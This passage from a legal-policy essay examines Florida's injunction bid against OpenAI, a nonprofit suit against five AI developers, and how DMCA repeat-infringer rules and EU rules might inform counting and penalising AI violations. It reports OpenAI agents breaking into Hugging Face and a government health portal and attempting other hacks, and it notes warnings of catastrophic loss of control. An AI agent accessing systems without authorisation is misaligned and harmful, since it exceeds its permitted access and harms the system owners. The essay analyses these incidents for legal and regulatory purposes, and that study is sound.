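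Salib has a good point about the provider, but it doesn't settle whether a ban would violate the users' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the recipients' rights, regardless of any rights the foreign senders had. A student who asks a chatbot about politics has a similar interest in receiving the answer. A ban on the whole chatbot would therefore probably raise a First Amendment question even if the output is nobody's speech.

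In another suit, a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University has argued that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has said that the chatbot gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity, as quoted in WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

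States may find it easier to defend laws against one kind of output. On 31 July 2026 a federal court denied xAI's request to suspend Minnesota's new law against AI nudification, and on 4 September it again refused to suspend the law, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The law stays in force while the suit continues, but the court has not made a final ruling. The law restricts only nudified images, so xAI can keep offering the rest of Grok.

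### What Florida wants a court to stop

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law. He also alleges that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, which would last until the court decides the case.

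Some headlines described this as an attempt to halt ChatGPT. The request is both narrower and broader than that. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from:

- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
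- misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is
- prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The motion also objects to ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person. Adults in Florida could keep using the existing ChatGPT, but the restriction on new models would affect people everywhere.

Some of the evidence about minors comes from the original suit. EPIC, a privacy group, summarises the suit's allegations in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), including that ChatGPT gave instructions to children considering suicide, helped users plan killings and made minors addicted. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the motion adds alleged violations of the federal law on children's online privacy. It also quotes researchers who tested how ChatGPT treats minors and concluded that "there are no guardrails".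 These are mostly allegations, and proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death would be as difficult here as in the lawsuits over GPT-4o.

Florida's evidence that OpenAI's systems escape their limits is better in one respect, because OpenAI has acknowledged several of the incidents. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and accessed an Australian government portal for health statistics without authorisation. The motion also cites an attack on RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and attempted hacks of US government websites. Axios had reported two days earlier that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

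To fill that gap, Florida argues that only "the grace of the Almighty" has kept an OpenAI agent from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid (quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). The incidents show that OpenAI has trouble containing its agents, but not how likely a disaster of that size is. A court would have to decide how much weight to give a harm that has not happened.

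### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Axios that people want to know that AI "is being developed safely". Pusateri added that the company would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI did not answer the allegations one by one in its public response.

Florida argues in its motion that OpenAI has in effect already agreed to the injunction: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The motion cites Paul Christiano, who warned when he joined OpenAI's board in September that a catastrophic loss of control was possible "in the very near term". It also cites an essay by OpenAI and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, which both support enforced slowdowns if necessary.

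This argument is clever but incomplete. A company can sincerely want a slowdown that applies to everyone and still oppose being the only one restricted, because its rivals would carry on. If the danger comes from the technology, stopping one developer may not reduce it much.

OpenAI had also just announced that it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only with more safeguards and "alignment improvements". This is close to what Florida wants. The main difference is that under the injunction a third party, rather than OpenAI, would decide when the safeguards are good enough. The pause weakens the case for an urgent order, but OpenAI can end it at any time.

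The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December. In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, still listed it as under deliberation.

### How the older cases apply to Florida's requests

Minnesota, Texas and New York also used public nuisance laws against the newspaper, the cinemas and the bookshop. Two of the three states lost in the Supreme Court, so the public nuisance label won't decide Florida's case. A court would have to look at what each part of Florida's request restricts.

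The requests about children's data and misleading claims are the easiest to grant. Collecting a child's data without consent is conduct, as in *Arcara*, and the TikTok ruling treats data protection as a reason unrelated to speech. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Neither order would take a lawful use of ChatGPT away from anyone, though Florida would still have to prove the facts.

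Keeping all minors off ChatGPT is harder to justify. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, because minors have free speech rights too. In 2025 it allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites, but that material was obscene for minors. Most of what teenagers ask a chatbot is more like homework than pornography. Florida would do better to argue that ChatGPT is a defective product for children, as Garcia argued about Character.AI, and to ask for specific changes such as parental controls or limits on emotional conversations.

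The legality of an order about how ChatGPT talks would depend most directly on whether its output is speech. If it is, OpenAI could cite *Near* and *Vance* against a ban on the word "I", because the ban would control the wording of future replies. If it isn't, the order would be more like a rule about product design. A court might avoid the problem by requiring a clear notice that the user is talking to a machine, which would be less restrictive either way.

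The request about new models is the hardest. OpenAI could compare it to *Vance*, because Florida wants to use what earlier models did as grounds for stopping models that nobody has trained yet. Florida could answer that breaking into a computer is no more a form of expression than prostitution in a bookshop. It could also cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that computer code can be speech but said the order targeted what the program did. That reasoning would fit fairly well with an order aimed at agents' ability to attack computer systems, but not with one aimed at models because of what they might say.

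Even if training counts as conduct, the remedy may be too broad. In *Arcara*, New York sought a one-year closure under a statute that specifically provided for it. Florida relies on general nuisance and deceptive trade laws, and wants the order before a trial has established anything. An injunction must also tell the defendant clearly what to do. Levy and Perl found that no major AI framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so the outside body approving OpenAI's guardrails would have to invent a standard. An order to keep agents disconnected from the internet during tests would be much clearer and address several of the incidents directly.

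The Court decided much of the TikTok case by deferring to Congress and the federal government on national security. Florida lacks that advantage too, because a county judge who stopped AI development across the country would have no such federal judgement to rely on. The Montana ruling also suggests that courts are wary of a state that acts as though it were the federal government.

### The suit against five developers

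On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

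The suit names five companies, which partly answers OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, though developers in China and elsewhere could continue. Another weakness is that California's main unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff, unlike a state prosecutor, to have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. A fear of future catastrophe doesn't obviously meet that requirement.

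Under the First Amendment, the nonprofits would need *Arcara* and *Corley*, the same cases Florida would need for its request about new models, and would have to persuade the court that developing a model is conduct. Their argument depends even more on prediction. In *Arcara*, the district attorney sought to close a bookshop because of things a deputy sheriff had already seen there, whereas the nonprofits want to prevent a disaster that the companies' leaders have only warned about. *TikTok v. Garland* shows that the Supreme Court will accept a restriction based on a future danger, at least when Congress has judged the danger serious enough to legislate. Congress has not made that judgement about frontier AI, so the nonprofits are asking a judge to make it first.

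## Repeat-infringer rules and the counting of violations

Anyone who wants to shut down a chatbot for its past violations has to decide which violations count. American copyright law has dealt with a similar problem since 1998, when Congress offered internet companies protection from damages if they cut off customers who repeatedly infringe copyright. Cutting off a household's internet is somewhat like banning a whole AI system, because a family can lose access to email, banking and schoolwork over some illegally downloaded songs.

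### Two undefined terms

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) created "safe harbors" that limit the liability of companies whose customers infringe copyright. Under section 512(i), a company qualifies only if it has "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of ending service to "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances". This is a repeat-offender rule, which punishes a record of violations more heavily than any single violation.

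The Act does not specify how many infringements make someone a repeat infringer, or over what period. Sawicki explains that companies and copyright owners turned to the courts for an answer. Twenty-five years after the Act, McGhee (2023) still called the standard for "appropriate circumstances" nonexistent.

### Cox's thirteen steps

The best-known answer came from lawsuits against Cox, a large American internet provider. When a copyright owner reported an infringement, Cox added it to the customer's count. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described what happened next in *BMG Rights Management v. Cox Communications* (2018).

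| Notice | Cox's response |
|---|---|
| 1st | None |
| 2nd to 7th | Warning email |
| 8th and 9th | Access to a warning page only, until the customer clicks to acknowledge it |
| 10th and 11th | Suspension until the customer calls a technician |
| 12th | Suspension until the customer speaks to a specialised technician |
| 13th | Suspension, and the first consideration of termination |

Cox counted at most one notice per customer per day, limited how many it would process from each copyright owner, and reset the count every six months. A customer with two notices a month would reach twelve before the count returned to zero.

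BMG, a music publisher, sued Cox in 2014. Cox argued that only people whom a court had found liable could be repeat infringers. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the threat of disconnection would hardly deter anyone if it applied only to people who had already lost lawsuits. On this reading, a repeat infringer is someone who infringes more than once, and the company has to judge that for itself.

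Cox lost its protection because it did not carry out its own policy. Stanford CIS (2018), an internet law centre, pointed out that the court did not criticise the policy's thirteen steps as too lenient. Until September 2012, Cox reactivated every customer it had terminated for infringement, which one executive explained let it "collect a few extra weeks of payments". Its terminations then fell from 15.5 a month to less than one. Customers who used too much bandwidth got only three strikes.

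The court overturned BMG's $25 million award and ordered a new trial because of a mistake in the jury instructions. But Cox had still lost the safe harbor for the period covered by the next lawsuit.

### The billion-dollar verdict

Sony and other music companies sued Cox over infringements that took place in 2013 and 2014. Their monitoring company had sent Cox 163,148 notices. Over the same period, Cox cut off 32 customers for breaking its acceptable-use rules and more than 600,000 for not paying, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications* (2024). A jury found Cox liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $99,830.29 for each, a total of $1 billion.

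The jury had found Cox liable on two theories. One was vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The Fourth Circuit rejected that theory because customers paid Cox the same monthly fee whatever they did online. The other was contributory liability, which applies to a company that knowingly helps someone infringe. The court upheld that part of the verdict because Cox had kept serving particular customers it expected to infringe again. It ordered a new trial on damages.

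In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Seven of them held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Under that rule, a provider is not contributorily liable merely because it knows that some customers infringe and does too little about it.

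Cox told the Supreme Court that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of identified infringement, which would mean that termination was hardly needed. But the figure is Cox's own, and it probably leaves out infringements reported in notices that Cox refused to process.

### What is left of the duty to disconnect

Section 512(i) set a condition for protection from lawsuits but did not require internet providers to disconnect anyone. A provider that ignored the condition risked losing a lawsuit. The 2026 ruling removed most of that risk for companies that only provide internet access. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, wrote that the safe harbor was now obsolete. A provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who admitted that another company had cut them off after years of piracy.

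Soon after the Cox ruling, record companies dropped claims for $2.6 billion against Verizon and $1.6 billion against Optimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court also vacated a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas provider. Another provider, RCN, says the case against it is the last of its kind, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

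Providers can still face vicarious liability after the Cox ruling. A federal judge in Seattle refused to reopen a $42 million judgment against a Ukrainian hosting company, partly because Cox did not deal with vicarious liability. The company had advertised its service as "DMCA Ignored", and the broadcaster DISH accused it of ignoring more than 500 notices (Van der Sar, in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*).

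Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, called the Supreme Court's brief treatment of the subject in *Cox v. Sony* "shocking", according to Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court's 'Shocking' Cox Opinion* (2026). In May she told Congress that internet companies now had less incentive to curb infringement, according to Complete Music Update's *This may be the "moment" to rewrite copyright law* (2026). Bercu replied in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) that the Court had not told providers to ignore infringement. Both are right, since a company may still disconnect pirates under its contracts but no longer has much to lose if it doesn't.

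Congress could change this by defining contributory liability in the statute or making some safe harbor conditions mandatory, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests. Members of both chambers have instead proposed letting courts order providers to block foreign piracy sites, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. Blocking would target the source of the copies without disconnecting customers.

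The Congressional Research Service expects the Cox ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over copyright infringement by their users. A general chatbot has many lawful uses, so a copyright owner would usually have to show that its provider encouraged infringement. But the ruling concerns who pays damages for someone else's infringement, and it does not limit a regulator's power to suspend a service. Cox also had far less control than a chatbot's provider, because it could not see what its customers were doing, while a chatbot's provider runs the model that processes each request and generates the reply.

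### France required a judge

France tried to make disconnection compulsory. In 2009 its parliament passed a law that let a new agency, HADOPI, warn internet subscribers and, if infringements continued, cut off their access for up to a year without a court order.

France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, struck down that power in *Decision no. 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009*. It held that freedom of communication now included access to the internet, so an administrative agency could not take that access away. The law had also reversed the presumption of innocence, because a subscriber had to prove that someone else had used the connection. The legal newsletter IRIS reported that the ruling left the agency able only to send warnings. A second law later that year gave the power to judges, but courts rarely used it, and in 2013 the government abolished disconnection as a penalty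 for failing to secure a connection.

Losing access to one chatbot is much less serious than losing access to the whole internet, so a regulator may not always need a judge before it suspends a chatbot. The point about innocence applies more directly, because a notice is an accusation, and thirteen of them do not prove thirteen violations. Someone can fake a screenshot of a harmful reply or leave out the earlier messages that produced it. A provider should be able to answer with its own logs before a report counts against it.

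### Four factors in place of a number

The EU's Digital Services Act does not use a fixed number of strikes. Under Article 23, an online platform must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, meaning content that a layperson can recognise as illegal without any real analysis. The platform has to warn the user first, and the suspension lasts for a reasonable period. Before deciding, it must consider at least:

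- the number of illegal items the user posted in a given period
- their share of everything the user posted in that period
- how serious the items and their consequences were
- the user's intention, if the platform can identify it.

Suppose two accounts each post 20 illegal items in a month, one out of 25 posts and the other out of 20,000. Illegal items make up 80 per cent of the first account's posts and 0.1 per cent of the second's. The first account probably exists to post illegal material, while the second might belong to a busy forum moderator who reposts things carelessly. But if the items show child abuse, the low share doesn't excuse the second account.

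Under Article 23, each platform weighs the factors case by case, so two platforms may treat the same user differently, but both must explain their policy in their terms and conditions, with examples. The article covers platform users and does not provide for suspending an AI system, but a regulator could ask the same questions about one.

### Why neither a count nor a rate is enough

Suppose a regulator bans any AI system after thirteen harmful replies. The table compares four hypothetical systems whose harmful replies are spread evenly over a 30-day month.

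| System (invented figures) | Replies a month | Harmful replies per million | Harmful replies a month | Time to reach thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tutor | 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 13 months |
| Chatbot A | 1 billion | 10 | 10,000 | 56 minutes |
| Chatbot B | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million | 34 seconds |
| Chatbot C | 1 billion | 0.1 | 100 | 4 days |

The tutor and Chatbot A produce harmful replies at the same rate, but the tutor would run for over a year before being banned and Chatbot A for less than an hour. Even Chatbot C, which is a hundred times as reliable as the tutor, would be banned after only four days. A six-month reset like Cox's would keep the tutor from being banned, since it would have only about six strikes by then. To avoid a ban over the same six months, a large chatbot could produce no more than one harmful reply in 500 million. Any fixed strike limit low enough to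 matter for a small system would therefore get every large one banned.

Such a ban might not reduce harm. If Chatbot A's users moved to 10,000 small tutors, they would still receive 10,000 harmful replies a month, but no tutor would come near the limit.

The rate is a better guide to how much lawful use a ban would remove for each harmful reply it prevents, because lawful use grows with traffic too. Banning either the tutor or Chatbot A would remove about 100,000 harmless replies for each harmful one. Banning Chatbot B, which has the same traffic as Chatbot A but a much higher error rate, would remove about 1,000. On this measure, the case for banning Chatbot B is a hundred times stronger if the harmful replies are equally serious.

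A low rate of harmful replies may not make a system safe. A hypothetical Chatbot D gives a billion replies a month, and only one is harmful, but that one helps somebody make a biological weapon. Its rate is a hundredth of Chatbot C's, so any limit based on the rate alone would pass it as the safest of the large systems. Random testing would not find the problem either. If testers try 3,000 random requests and see no failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, but ruling out a rate of one in a billion with the same confidence would take three billion tests. It would be much better to test directly for the few kinds of reply that could cause a disaster.

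A provider can also lower its rate of harmful replies without making its system safer. If Chatbot A starts answering a billion weather questions a month, its rate halves while the number of harmful replies stays the same. The regulator should therefore compare harmful replies with requests of a similar kind, such as requests to edit photographs of people. Grok's case did not depend on the choice of measure, since both the number of sexualised images and their share of its image posts were very high.

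### Users, models and providers

Section 512(i) treats the customer as the offender, but notices identify a connection rather than a person. Sotomayor cited university housing, hospitals and smaller internet providers, where thousands of people may share one connection. The same problem arises when a business builds a product on someone else's AI model, because closing the business's account over a few people's jailbreaks would cut off the product's other users.

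Counting harmful replies per account helps show where the fault lies. If 40 accounts prompted 9,000 of Chatbot A's 10,000 harmful replies, the provider can stop most of the harm by closing those accounts. If the replies instead went to 9,500 people who asked ordinary questions, closing accounts would stop almost none of the harm, and the fault lies in the model or its filters.

The effort a user made matters too. A harmful answer to a plain request should count against the provider, but one that took 200 attempts and an unknown jailbreak is more the user's responsibility. Responsibility shifts toward the provider once that jailbreak is public and the provider has had time to block it. The model cannot pay a fine or respond to a warning, so calling it the offender only makes sense as shorthand for a fault in the model. Assessing intention under Article 23 then means assessing what the provider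 knew and wanted.

A strict count would also be easy to abuse. A rival company could collect thirteen harmful replies in an afternoon by trying thousands of prompts. Such tests are useful for showing what a system can do, but they don't show how often ordinary users get harmful replies. Article 23 also requires platforms to suspend processing reports from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, and an AI regulator would need a similar rule.

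### One flaw and thousands of outputs

The damages in the music companies' case depended on how works were counted. Cox argued that all the songs on an album should count as one work, and that a recording and the composition it contains should also count as one. If every ten of the 10,017 works had counted as one (an invented ratio), the same award per work would have totaled about $100 million instead of $1 billion.

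The gap can be far wider with an AI system. If a faulty update lets an image generator undress people in photographs, and users make 50,000 such images overnight, the regulator could count 50,000 violations or one. The higher count is more accurate for compensation, because each person pictured has suffered a separate harm. But one is the better count for a repeat-offender rule, which punishes a company for failing to change after earlier violations, because this provider has not yet had a chance to change anything.

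That argument weakens with every day after someone reports the flaw. Suppose the provider could have switched off the feature within two days but took thirty. It would be fair to record one violation for the flaw and another for each of the 28 days of delay. A provider that ignored one flaw would then have a worse record than a provider that fixed ten flaws immediately, even if the ten produced more bad images. The images would still matter for compensation and for judging how serious each flaw was.

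### Records across versions

Cox employees could disconnect a customer, reconnect them soon afterwards and reset their violation count to zero. The Fourth Circuit treated such terminations as a symbolic gesture. Similarly, an update to a chatbot should not clear its provider's record of violations.

The regulator can check whether an old fault has returned by keeping the prompts that exposed it, writing new variations so that the provider cannot pass by training only on the old ones, and running both sets on each new version. Suppose the old model failed 200 of 1,000 tests. If the new one fails 190, the fault is the same and the fault's record should continue. If the new one fails two, the regulator can reasonably treat the fault as repaired. The regulator should still record how long the repair took, because that helps to predict how the provider will handle the next fault.

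This also works when several products share a model. A fault that the tests reproduce in every product belongs to the model and should count against the model wherever it is used. A fault that appears in only one product probably comes from that product's own filter or instructions, and should stay on that company's record even if the company switches to another model.

Old faults should still eventually count for less. The twelve-month period in the EU's broadcasting rules seems reasonable for AI too, but it should start when the provider fixes the fault, so that a provider cannot wait for an unfixed fault to expire.

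### Ignoring a reported flaw

A provider's failure to fix a reported flaw should usually count for more than the number of harmful outputs. That number depends heavily on traffic and on how hard people look for such outputs, while the provider's response to a report shows whether a narrower measure is likely to work. The first Cox ruling supports this view because the court accepted a lenient policy but objected to the company's refusal to apply it. In 2026, the Supreme Court held that knowledge and inaction do not make a provider liable for its customers' infringements. That ruling is largely compatible with this view because it concerned liability, whereas a regulator choosing between a filter and a ban has to predict what the provider will do next.

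Counting ignored reports toward a ban has limits. Some reports are wrong, and some flaws can't be fixed quickly. A provider should not be banned for ignoring complaints about mild swearing, however many it ignores. If a system has helped someone make a weapon, a regulator should not wait to see whether the provider ignores the report.

A rule based on knowledge also gives companies a reason to avoid knowing. BMG's agent sent Cox millions of notices that included offers to settle for twenty or thirty dollars. Cox objected to the offers and deleted the notices without reading them, so none counted as a strike against a customer. An AI provider could likewise stop testing its models or stop reading the reports it receives. The law usually treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a report should count even if the provider chose not to read it.
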